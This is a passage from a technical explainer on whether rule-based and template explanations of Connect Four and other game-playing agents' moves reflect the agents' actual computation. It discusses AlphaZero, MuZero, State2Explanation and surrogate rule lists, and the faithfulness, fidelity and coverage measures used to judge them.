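# Rule-based explanations of a game-playing agent's moves and how far they reflect its reasoning

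## What it means to explain a game-playing agent's move after the fact

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or Connect Four. Many of the strongest agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays, receives a reward that depends on the result, and adjusts itself to earn more. It stores what it has learned in the weights of a neural network, which are often millions of numbers, none labelled "threat" or "defence". A post-hoc explanation is an account of a move that a separate process produces after the agent has chosen the move. In a simple version, a second program checks the board for familiar patterns and fills in a sentence such as "column 4, because it blocks a win".

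In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. A disc falls to the lowest empty cell of its column, and the first player to line up four discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. An agent's move in column 4 might be explained as a block. Anyone looking at the board can check in a few seconds whether the move blocks anything. Whether the block influenced the agent's choice is much harder to find out, and depends on how the agent chooses moves.

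### How an agent comes to its move

Programs for board games have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which gives each position a numerical score. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. For decades people wrote the evaluation function by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish, which adds up weighted features such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. The explanation "it makes the king safer" can therefore refer to an actual term in such an engine's evaluation.

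AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that the same paper introduced, has no such terms. It starts from random weights and the rules of the game, and learns only from games against itself. One neural network takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move, and $v$, the agent's value estimate, is a prediction of the result, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The agent's policy is the learned function that takes a position and returns a move, or a probability for each legal move.

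In these training games the agent does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a search, which returns a revised set of move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Once the game has ended with result $z$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next search, and the cycle repeats. Neither the games nor the formula contains named patterns or reasons for moves. If the trained network blocks threats, it does so because blocking helped to reduce $l$, but training does not determine whether the network computes anything like "threat".

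The search is Monte Carlo tree search. It makes many passes through a tree of continuations, each starting from the current position. At every position on the way down it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ counts the passes that have tried it and $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position. A move with a high probability gets early attention, which fades as visits pile up unless the results are good. When a pass reaches a new position, the network scores it and the score travels back up the path, changing sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent then chooses its move from the visit counts at the root.

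Search can lead an agent to play a different move from the one its network prefers. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a network whose preferred move wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of that line and spends more visits on a safer alternative. An explanation based only on the network's probabilities would then describe a move the agent did not play. Search can also make an agent much stronger. Braun's network rated 1,658 on an Elo scale when it played straight from its policy and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. On that scale, a lead of just 400 points means an expected score of about 91%.

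MuZero, a later DeepMind system, searches without using the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three learned functions it uses instead. The first turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move and produces the next hidden state, and the third predicts the policy and the value from each hidden state. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. It is trained so that its hidden states predict policy, value and reward well, with no requirement that they match real positions. A pattern checker that can inspect the actual board may therefore have nothing to inspect in the continuations that MuZero searched.

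Other agents play without searching a tree. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) start from a chess network that has learned to imitate the visit counts of a search, so that a single pass through the network yields a move. The same network, BT4 from the Leela Chess Zero project, won all five games against a human rated above 2100 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" to "grandmaster" because the high ratings in this line of work come from online blitz and engine matches. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network that estimates only values, without move probabilities. Their Connect Four agent tries each legal move, scores the resulting position and plays the move with the best score, which takes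 at most seven evaluations. It played nearly as well as an AlphaZero agent that chose moves by a very different computation, using 512 simulations per move, and averaged −0.09 against it on a scale from −1 (all losses) to +1 (all wins).

### Post-hoc and built-in explanation

Instead of explaining an agent from outside, developers can build one that people can read. A decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions is its own explanation, because it reaches a move by following those questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model and can be informative without exposing the mechanism.

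Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the original model's computation in every respect would equal the model and make it unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is sound, but it does not establish how often or where a given explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that also needs checking. They point to attention weights in language models, which researchers considered readable until later studies cast doubt on them.

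Surveys of the field usually use "post-hoc" to mean after training, as Saulières (2025) reports in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. For a single move, it matters more how much the process that explains the move has in common with the process that chose it. A Connect Four pattern checker may need only the board and the move, in which case it would print the same sentence whether AlphaZero, a child or a random number generator chose the move. Other methods also use the agent's value estimates, its search results, or its moves in thousands of other positions. Without input of this kind, an explanation cannot contain information about the specific agent beyond the move itself.

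Explanations also differ in scope. Saulières calls an explanation local if it accounts for one choice of action and global if it describes the whole policy. "Column 4, because it blocks a win" is local. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a rule list, fitted to imitate the agent's moves. It is a global explanation, although the rule that fired can also be used to explain a single move. Local and global explanations are easy to confuse because readers who hear a reason for one move tend to assume it reflects a general habit.

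### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For a game-playing agent, that process is whatever led the policy, with or without search, to its move. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then comments on another model's decisions. Its training makes it more likely to produce sentences that people would accept, but does not tie those sentences to the other model.

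Two of their warnings also apply to board games. One is that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The other is that evaluators should not grade explanations against correct answers. Perfect solvers exist for Connect Four, but they show what the agent should have done. A faithful explanation has to give the causes of the move the agent actually made, even if that move was wrong.

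Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine an explainer that highlights sensible-looking words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. It would help people make better decisions by showing them when to trust the model, even though every highlighted word would misrepresent how the model worked. An explanation's usefulness is therefore not evidence of its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, perhaps high for some kinds of input and low for others.

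The literature does not consistently distinguish "faithfulness" from "fidelity". *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) uses the terms interchangeably for closeness to the true patterns in the data, and *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) puts both under one heading. Separating them is useful because a surrogate can score well on fidelity, the share of positions on which it picks the same move as the policy, without being faithful.

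### Four claims in one sentence

"Column 4, because it blocks a win" sounds like a single statement. A reader may take it to make any of four claims:

- The board claim: it is true of the board. The opponent could complete a line of four by playing column 4 next, and the agent's disc now occupies that cell.
- The game claim: it is a good reason in the game. Blocking there is something a sound player would do in this position, and for that reason.
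- The prediction claim: it predicts the agent's other moves. Someone who expects this agent to block such threats will be right about what it plays elsewhere.
- The computation claim: it describes the computation that produced the move. Something in the network or the search registered the threat, and that is what led to column 4.

Even the claim about the board can be wrong if the checker is careless. Suppose the opponent has three discs in the third row and needs the cell in column 4 to complete the line, but column 4 is empty. A disc dropped there lands in the bottom row, so it does not block the line.

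An explanation can be true of the board without giving a good reason for the move. Suppose the opponent in Connect Four holds the bottom cells of columns 1, 2 and 3, with two more discs stacked on the one in column 3. The opponent can win by completing the row in column 4 or the stack in column 3. The agent plays column 4, and the explanation that this blocks a win is true, but the opponent then wins in column 3. As Böck (2025) notes in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, a player cannot stop two threats at once. The block was therefore no better than any other move, unless the agent could have won immediately, in which case blocking was a blunder.

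Without the second threat, blocking is the only move that avoids losing at once, so the game claim holds. The prediction claim may still fail, because the agent might not block in the next position. It might block rows and stacks reliably but often miss diagonals. Strong agents do depart from best play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) compared an AlphaZero-style Connect Four agent with a perfect solver on 56 positions reached by random moves, and the agent chose a best move in 33 of them. The solver scores a quick win above a slow one, so some of the 23 misses may have been slower wins rather than real mistakes, and the figures do not show how many involved a threat. Even so, they show that we cannot infer the agent's habits from what good play requires.

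Even if the agent blocks whenever blocking matters, so that the prediction claim also holds, the computation claim can be false. Böck produced an 89.6-gigabyte table that records, for every Connect Four position, whether the player to move wins, draws or loses. A program could play by looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best recorded result. Whenever a block is the only move that does not lose, this program blocks, so "it blocks a win" always predicts its move in those positions. But the program chooses that move by comparing stored results, without testing for a threat.

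Rudin makes the same point with an example from criminal justice. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race, may agree closely with a second model that does use race, because all three are correlated in the data. The second model would then misdescribe what the first computes, even though their predictions match well. These correlations are even tighter in board games, where a move that blocks a threat often also takes a central cell, extends the player's own line and raises the value estimate. Any of these could be the reason the agent chose the move. If the agent uses search, a claim about its computation must also specify whether the threat mattered in the network's initial probabilities, in the value estimates deeper in the tree, or only in a continuation where the opponent completed the line.

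The computation claim can be true even when the board claim and the game claim are false. An agent might play column 4 because its network responded to a threat that was not there. A faithful explanation of that move would give a reason that is false of the board and bad in the game, and most readers would find it less convincing than a simple sentence about a real feature of the position. Plausibility comes mostly from the board and game claims, which a person can check by looking at the board. Faithfulness concerns the computation claim, so testing it requires examining the agent.

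## Turning board features into a written reason

A very short program can produce an explanation like "column 4, because it blocks a win". It tests the board for a few features and looks up a sentence that a person wrote in advance for the features it finds. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, built such a system for Connect Four and for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft by firing its engines. They used the sentences to reward an agent during training and to explain a trained agent's moves to novices, whose own play improved.

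### From board tests to sentences

Das and colleagues call their features "concepts". A concept should come from human knowledge of the game, relate to the goal, and apply to many positions. In chess, "king safety" qualifies, but "Knight in A4" does not, because on its own it has no connection with checkmate. The first requirement also excludes "higher Q-value". A Q-value is the agent's own estimate of the reward that a move will bring. An expert might translate a higher Q-value into "capturing a queen", which is easier to understand but describes the board rather than the agent's estimate.

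Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, solved the game in a master's thesis, and Das and colleagues drew on its strategies for five features:

- Win: the move completes four in a row.
- Block: the move stops the opponent from winning.
- Open three: the move makes three in a row.
- Blocked three: the move makes three in a row, but the opponent's discs prevent a fourth.
- Centre: the move "provides center dominance".

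A program can test whether a move blocks the opponent by putting the opponent's disc in that cell instead and checking whether it completes a line of four. Das and colleagues describe their test as looking for a three-in-a-row pattern that the other player's disc blocks. Taken literally, that test would miss an opponent who holds columns 1, 2 and 4 of a row and needs column 3. Their paper does not define centre dominance. Every example sentence that mentions it recommends column 4, the middle column, but another example recommends column 4 and gives making a three as the only reason, so the test may require more than a disc in that column.

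The tests return a set of features. Each set has one fixed sentence, and the program fills in the column number.

| Features that hold | Wording after "Play column N" | Labelled moves |
|---|---|---|
| Win | because it "leads to a four-in-a-row win" | 23,137 |
| Block | because it "blocks the opponent from a win" | 25,352 |
| Block, open three | because it "creates a three-in-a-row" and also "blocks the opponent from a win" | 10,668 |
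| Block, centre | because it "provides center dominance and blocks the opponent from a win" | 4,940 |
| Open three | because it "creates a three-in-a-row" | 43,896 |
| Open three, centre | because it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row" | 6,901 |
| Centre | because it "provides center dominance" | 30,591 |
| Blocked three | "as a neutral move", with a mention of the blocked three | 21,911 |
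| None | "as a generic move not tied to a particular strategy" | 160,242 |

The counts come from 327,638 moves that Das and colleagues sampled from an expert agent and labelled with the tests. Nearly half of the moves passed no test and got the "generic move" sentence. Another 7% only made a blocked three, which the system also describes as neutral, so it gives no reason for more than half of the expert's moves.

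Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only nine rows. Suppose one player, O, holds the bottom cells of columns 1, 2 and 3, while the other, X, holds those of columns 5 and 6 and has a third disc above O's in column 1. If X plays column 4, the move blocks a win, takes the centre and makes an open three. No sentence in the table covers all three features. Whoever writes the labelling program has to decide which reason to drop, and does so without considering the agent.

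### Retrieving the sentence with a learned model

In Connect Four, a program could run the tests and look up the sentence directly. Das and colleagues trained a model to choose the sentence instead, because they also had in mind tasks where nobody can write such tests and the labels might come from crowd workers or from players who think aloud.

Their joint embedding model turns both moves and sentences into lists of 16 numbers, called embeddings, and learns to place each move close to its correct sentence. One part of the model reads the board before and after the move, which together show what the move was, along with the player's identity and whether the game has ended. Another part reads the words of the sentence. For training, Das and colleagues paired every labelled move with its correct sentence and with each of the eight others, which gave 2,948,742 pairs. Training reduces the quantity

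$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert m_i - e_i \rVert - y_i\right)^2$$

where $m_i$ is the embedding of the move, $e_i$ is the embedding of the sentence, and $y_i$ is 0 for a correct pair and 1 for an incorrect one. A correct pair adds nothing to the loss if its two embeddings coincide, and an incorrect pair adds nothing if they are exactly 1 apart. At a distance of 0.3, a correct pair adds 0.09 and an incorrect pair adds 0.49.

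To explain a new move, the model computes the move's embedding and ranks the nine sentences by their distance from it. The program prints the nearest sentence. It cannot combine sentences or write new ones.

The model's recall, meaning how often the correct sentence ranks at or near the top of the list, averaged about 88% on moves held back from training. When Das and colleagues checked the model in use during an agent's training, the nearest sentence was wrong 13.9% of the time. A program that always printed the "generic move" sentence would be wrong for about 51% of the labelled moves. The model had most trouble with blocks and blocked threes, perhaps because they occur in more varied positions.

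These errors affect the claim about the board, since the program can report a block where there is none or miss a real one. Better retrieval would fix them but would add no information about the agent. Although the training moves came from an expert agent, the labels came from the board tests, so a perfect model would only reproduce the results of those tests.

### One position, several possible sentences

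The wording of an explanation can change while the agent and its move stay the same. In position A, X moved first, each side has three discs on the board, and it is X's turn:

```
row 2   X X . . . . .
row 1   O O O . . . X
        1 2 3 4 5 6 7
```

O threatens to win along the bottom row by playing column 4. X cannot win at once, so column 4 is the only move that does not lose on O's next turn. It is also the middle column. If any disc there counts as taking the centre, both the block and the centre features hold, and the template produces two reasons, both true of the board. It lists the centre first, although the threat alone makes column 4 necessary and a player who cared only about the centre would find the right move by luck.

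Another author might have ranked the features and printed only the highest one. The explanation would then be "column 4, because it blocks a win" if blocks ranked first, or "column 4, because it takes the centre" if the centre did. The first might lead a reader to expect the agent to defend well elsewhere, and the second to expect it to favour the middle column. Neither expectation would be justified, because the author chose the ranking.

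A program can also use a priority order to choose its moves. Allis lists four rules for tic-tac-toe: win if you can, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, otherwise prefer a corner to an edge. If a program follows this list, "it blocks a win" is a faithful explanation of any move the second rule selected. If a neural network chose the move, a reader can conclude from the same explanation only that the move passed a board test.

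Allis uses the list to show that reasonable rules can lose. Suppose the opponent opens in a corner, the program takes the centre, and the opponent takes the opposite corner. The program has nothing to block, so it takes a third corner. The opponent has to block in the last corner, which creates two ways to win. "It takes a corner" would then correctly describe the program's computation but be a bad reason for the move.

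Filtering the features also changes the written reason. In Lunar Lander, several features hold at almost every step, so Das and colleagues keep only those that matter to the landing at that moment. In one of their examples, the filter removes a reason about speed and keeps the reasons about position and tilt. To set the thresholds, an expert looked for turning points in a well-trained agent's flights. One was a horizontal position of 0.15, where the agent began firing its left engine to correct its drift.

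The filter therefore contains some information about how that agent generally behaves. But once the expert has set the thresholds, the filter works the same way for every agent, and it does not show that position rather than speed led to a particular firing. Das and colleagues did not filter their Connect Four sentences. A similar filter would probably remove the centre from the explanation in position A, because only the threat affects who wins on the next turn. To learn which feature mattered to the agent, an experimenter would have to change the position and run the agent again.

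### Same move, same sentence

Let $s$ be the position before a move and $a$ the move. Each feature is a test $\varphi_k(s,a)$ that returns 1 if the feature holds and 0 if it does not. The program collects the features that hold,

$$C(s,a) = \{k : \varphi_k(s,a) = 1\}$$

and a table $T$ turns the set into a sentence:

$$g(s,a) = T\big(C(s,a),\,a\big)$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ does not appear in this definition. It contributes only the move, $a = \pi(s)$. For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, therefore,

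$$\pi_1(s) = \pi_2(s) \;\Rightarrow\; g(s,\pi_1(s)) = g(s,\pi_2(s))$$

Replacing the table with the learned retrieval model leads to the same result. The model's inputs are the board before the move, the board after it, and facts that follow from the two boards, so it prints the same sentence for every agent that makes the move, whether or not that sentence is correct.

Information theory gives another way to put this. Suppose someone picks an agent $\Pi$ at random from a collection and the program prints a sentence $E$ about its move. Then

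$$I(\Pi; E \mid s, a) = 0$$

which means that a person who already knows the position and the move learns nothing further about the agent from the sentence. The person may still learn something about Connect Four, such as the existence of a threat they had overlooked.

Three very different players can all choose column 4 in position A. A random player does so one time in seven. Connect 4 Solver's *Rules of the Game* describes a program that calculates the exact outcome of every playable column, with higher scores for better moves. It would give column 4 the highest score because every other column loses on the next turn. A trained network might choose column 4 because of the threat, the centre, or some pattern that has no name. The rule-based explanation gives the same two reasons for all three players, even though the random player didn't choose the column for any reason.

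The sentence is probably right about a strong agent. If an agent almost never falls for a simple threat, it is reasonable to infer that its choice of column 4 depends on O's three discs in some way. But the evidence for this is the agent's record, not the sentence. The record also doesn't show how the discs mattered, since a program that used Böck's table would choose column 4 too.

Researchers have tested other kinds of explanation for the same weakness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) examines methods that mark which parts of an input most affect a network's output. Its test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient-based explanation is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes when the weights change. But a sentence made from board features changes only if the move does,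 so a randomized network that happens to play column 4 in position A gets the same sentence as the trained network.

Looking at more positions helps if the agents sometimes choose different moves, but policies can behave identically and still differ internally. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks to imitate the same optimal policy, each starting from different random weights. They then used a model checker, software that can work through every relevant state a policy can reach, to find networks that behaved identically. Some of these networks differed in which inputs affected their output most. For example, one might be most sensitive to fuel and another to position.

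If two networks behave identically, fixed tests on states and actions would produce the same explanation for both every time. Gross and colleagues measured sensitivity with a saliency method, which does not fully describe what either network computes. Their results still show that networks can behave identically while depending on their inputs in different ways.

Templates can give information about an agent if they include values taken from it. Saulières describes a 2016 system by Wang and colleagues that also uses fixed sentences and fills them with quantities from the agent's decision model, such as the expected reward and the probabilities of different outcomes. If those quantities change, the sentence can change even when the action stays the same.

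### Features that also shaped the agent's training

State2Explanation is more complicated than an ordinary pattern checker because its features also helped to train the agent. A Connect Four agent usually receives a reward only when the game ends. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards during the game so that the agent gets feedback sooner. Das and colleagues trained a MuZero agent this way. After each move, the retrieval model picked a sentence and the program looked up the reward for that sentence's features. A win was worth 10, a block 5, and an open three or the centre 1 each. Blocked threes and generic moves earned nothing.

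The shaped agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an unshaped MuZero agent to reach a similar win rate. Retrieval errors did not slow it significantly compared with an agent rewarded by expert-written rules. The features therefore influenced the shaped agent's weights. If it blocks in position A, the reward for blocking may have helped train it to do so.

That training history does not show whether the computation claim is true. When the agent chooses a move in a real game, training has ended and it has only its weights and the board to work from. The network may have learned to detect threats, and it may also have learned some other pattern that usually accompanied the reward, such as a disc next to several of the opponent's.

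MuZero's design gives some reason to expect a closer connection. Its network also learns to predict rewards, so a shaped network has to represent something that helps predict the reward for blocking. But the reward depended on the retrieved sentence, even when that sentence was wrong. A network that predicted the reward perfectly would have learned when the retrieval model prints a sentence about blocking, which is not quite the same as when a move blocks a win.

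Even a network that detects threats accurately might not use them the way the written reason suggests. "Blocks the opponent from a win" suggests that the agent moved to avoid a loss, but the network might rate the move highly because each block earned 5 points in training, half as much as a win.

The unshaped agent reached a similar win rate later, so strong play did not require the extra rewards. If both agents play column 4 in position A, they get the same sentence, although the features it names contributed to only one agent's training rewards.

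### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The five features cover only a small part of what Allis found. A threat is an empty cell where a player could complete a line of four, and a central idea of the thesis is that a threat's value depends on its row. The other player avoids the cell directly below it, since a disc there would make the threat playable. But as the rest of the board fills up, someone eventually has to play there. Chess players call this need to make an unwanted move zugzwang.

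Counting discs shows who will have to make that move. When six columns are full and one is empty, there are 36 discs on the board, so it is the turn of X, who moved first. X then gets rows 1, 3 and 5 of the last column, and O gets rows 2, 4 and 6. X can therefore usually make use of threats in odd rows, and O of threats in even rows. Allis works out what happens when each side has one threat, the two are in different columns, and no others arise:

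| Row of X's threat | Row of O's threat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Odd | Even | X wins |
| Even | Even | O wins |
| Even | Odd | Draw |
| Odd | Odd | Normally neither threat succeeds |

X wins the first case because O refuses to play below X's threat, which leaves an odd number of empty cells in that column. This reverses the count in the rest of the board, so X gets the even rows and can fill the cell that O needed. O eventually has to play below X's threat. None of this affects the open-three feature, so X gets the same sentence for a three that needs a cell in row 3 as for one that needs row 4, although only the row 3 three is normally useful in the long run.

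One of Allis's example games contains a position in which the five features miss the point entirely. It is O's turn:

```
row 6   . . . O . . .
row 5   . . . X . . .
row 4   . . . X . . .
row 3   . . X X . . .
row 2   . . O O O . .
row 1   . . X X O . .
        1 2 3 4 5 6 7
```

O has threats in row 2 of columns 2 and 6, and X will eventually have to play below one of them. X can escape this by taking the bottom cell of column 1, which threatens to complete the bottom row in column 2. O has to block there, and X then takes the cell above, completing a diagonal from the bottom of column 1 to row 4 of column 4. O should therefore play column 1 first, and Allis shows that O then wins.

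O's move in column 1 does not win immediately, make a three or take the centre. It is not a block either, because X could not have completed a line in that cell on the next turn. Even if every test worked perfectly, the system would call this winning move "a generic move not tied to a particular strategy". That label means only that the move met none of the tests' conditions, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agent had no plan.

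Counting threats would not have helped much. Later in the same game, X can complete a line in any of ten empty cells and O in only four, but O still wins because X has to play at the bottom of column 2 or 6, and O then takes the cell above.

Das and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their definition of a concept. It does not cover moves that matter only because they prepare a later one, such as a pawn move that makes it possible to capture a rook two moves later.

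Allis's program VICTOR uses nine strategic rules, each proved correct. One of them, Claimeven, lets O secure an empty cell in an even row by replying there as soon as X plays the cell below. To evaluate a position for O, VICTOR lists every line that X could still complete and looks for a set of rules that together stop them all. Two rules can conflict by requiring different replies to the same move. If even one line remains open, the set guarantees nothing.

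In VICTOR, the reason for a move can be a plan for the whole board. A yes-or-no feature could record that such a plan exists, but one fixed sentence could not describe the plan. VICTOR evaluates positions by finding these sets of rules, so listing the rules would faithfully explain its evaluation.

The nine rules alone could not settle the game on the standard board after X opens in the centre, the only first move that forces a win. Allis had to add a search to prove that X wins. According to Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground*, James Allen had announced a solution 15 days before Allis.

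Developers could add odd and even threats to the five features, but each set of features needs its own sentence, and each new feature doubles the number of possible sets. Ten features would allow 1,024 sets. Developers could also have software search for features, as *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) does, though the paper's score does not measure whether the features match an engine's internal reasoning. More features would make more sentences true and useful, but they would not affect the argument about identical moves, because the new tests would still take only a position and a move as input.

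### A general catalogue of game concepts

*General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger vocabulary for board games in general, with 428 concepts for Ludii, a system that represents many different games in a common language. Ludii builds each game from small units called ludemes, which cover things like boards, pieces and types of move. Software can find many of the concepts by reading these units. For example, a game has the concept "hop capture" if its rules include a hop that removes a piece.

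The concepts fall into seven categories: properties, equipment, rules, mathematics, metrics, visual style and implementation. Some concepts are yes-or-no, such as whether a game involves chance, and others are numbers, such as how many players it has. Ludii reads some from the rules and measures others by playing the game many times. For example, players can win Havannah by forming a loop or by connecting parts of the board's edge, and in 10,000 random games, 73% ended with a loop and 27% with a connection. Piette and colleagues point out that such figures depend on who is playing.

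Ludii can also attach concepts to single moves, but these mostly classify the move without relating it to winning. In tic-tac-toe, every move adds a piece to the board, so the concept "add" doesn't distinguish a move that blocks the opponent from a mistake. State2Explanation has only five features, far fewer than Ludii's concepts, but they are more useful for explaining a Connect Four move because each relates the move to making or preventing a line of four.

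Piette and colleagues also suggest using their concepts to explain an agent's play, though they did not test this. They propose recording the agent's moves and looking for correlations between the concepts of the moves and those of the positions in which it made them. If an agent captured only in positions with certain concepts, that pattern could help describe its strategy. An agent that captured at every opportunity would produce a different pattern, so this method can distinguish agents that behave differently. Two agents that always chose the same moves would still get the same explanation.

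## Fitting rules to an agent's recorded moves

Readers learn more about an agent from rules fitted to its own play than from rules written in advance, such as "it blocks a win." A researcher can record hundreds or thousands of the agent's moves and run a program that searches for rules that reproduce them. The resulting rule set, or surrogate, will differ between an agent that blocks threats and one that ignores them.

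### From a record of play to a rule

The researcher lets the agent play and records each position with the move the agent chose. A program then tests each position for a set of board features, producing a row of yes-or-no answers labelled with that move. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree or rule list to these rows.

Most algorithms grow a tree from the top, choosing at each step the feature that best separates the agent's moves. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

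$$G = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

where $p_a$ is the share of positions in which the agent played move $a$. Suppose the agent played column 4 in five of ten positions and column 3 in the other five, so that $G = 0.5$. In four of the ten, the opponent threatened to win in column 4, and the agent played there every time. Those four positions have an impurity of 0. The other six, with one move in column 4 and five in column 3, have an impurity of 0.28. The weighted average is 0.17, and if no other feature brings it lower, the threat becomes the first test in the tree. The algorithm then repeats the procedure within each branch.

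To explain a move, a program applies the decision tree's tests to the position until it reaches a leaf, then prints the tests along that path and the resulting move, such as "the opponent threatens column 4, so play column 4". With a rule list, the program checks the rules in order and applies the first one whose condition holds.

The algorithm compares only features and moves. If some other feature had held in the same four positions as the threat, it would have scored the same, and the choice between the two would have been arbitrary. Like a template, the fitted tree cannot distinguish between agents that always make the same moves as each other.

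### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Let $\pi$ be the policy, $h$ the surrogate and $S$ a set of test positions. Fidelity is the share of those positions on which the two choose the same move:

$$F(h,\pi) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{h(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

*ReShap* (2026), which fits surrogates to agents for Atari games and other tasks, uses this definition. Two further measures apply to a single rule $r$. If $S_r$ is the set of positions in which the surrogate applies the rule and $a_r(s)$ is the move it recommends, then

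$$\text{coverage}(r) = \frac{|S_r|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{precision}(r) = \frac{1}{|S_r|}\sum_{s \in S_r}\mathbb{1}\{a_r(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Coverage is how often the rule applies. Precision, which many papers call accuracy, is how often the agent's move matches the rule when the rule applies.

All three can be high while the surrogate fails where the choice is hard. Take an invented Connect Four agent and a surrogate with two rules. The first rule is to play wherever the opponent could otherwise complete a line of four on the next turn. The second, for all other positions, is to play the open column nearest the centre. The test set has 1,000 positions:

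| Kind of position | Number | The agent's move | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 900 | The open column nearest the centre | 900 |
| The opponent threatens to win next turn | 60 | Blocks | 60 |
| A disc in the column nearest the centre would let the opponent win on top of it | 40 | Plays elsewhere | 0 |

The surrogate's fidelity is 96%. The second rule has 94% coverage and a precision of 900/940, or about 96%. Yet in all 40 positions with a trap, the surrogate's move falls into the trap and the agent's move avoids it. A reader who used the rules to predict the agent would expect it to lose games that it wins.

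Suppose another surrogate adds a rule against playing below a cell where the opponent could win. It matches the agent in all 100 dangerous positions. In 50 of the quiet positions, two columns are equally close to the centre, and the surrogate picks a different one from the agent. Its fidelity is only 95%, although it describes the agent much better.

Researchers could report fidelity separately for each kind of position, if they know in advance which kinds matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that predict from tables of data, instead requires a rule's accuracy on the task to be within three percentage points of the model's. This is meant to exclude rules that match the model on average but fail on hard examples. The rule must also keep matching after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model the rule names. This is a much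 stronger test of whether the rule describes the model's computation than fidelity, which is measured without changing the model or its input.

The test positions should also be new to the surrogate, since a large enough tree can memorise the moves it was fitted to. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 recorded decisions and measures fidelity on 20,000 others. Each tree has a maximum depth of 15 and about 1,800 tests. A person could read the 15 or fewer tests that lead to one decision, but could hardly take in the whole tree.

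Even new positions may be too similar to the old ones if they come from the agent's own games. A surrogate that plays for itself can make a move the agent would never make and reach a position the agent has never reached. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree imitates a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. The network applies force smoothly, but the tree switches rapidly between pushing one way and the other when it controls the cart.

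### A few squares of mud

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of simple rules that miss the important cases. An agent walks across a 20-by-20 grid to the top right corner. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for stepping into one of a few muddy squares near the middle. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good.

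An ordinary rule learner treats only one of two equally good moves as correct, and so has to explain differences that mean nothing. Coppens and colleagues instead gave each state $s$ a set of acceptable actions,

$$L(s) = \{a : \pi(s,a) \ge 0.9 \max_{a'} \pi(s,a')\}$$

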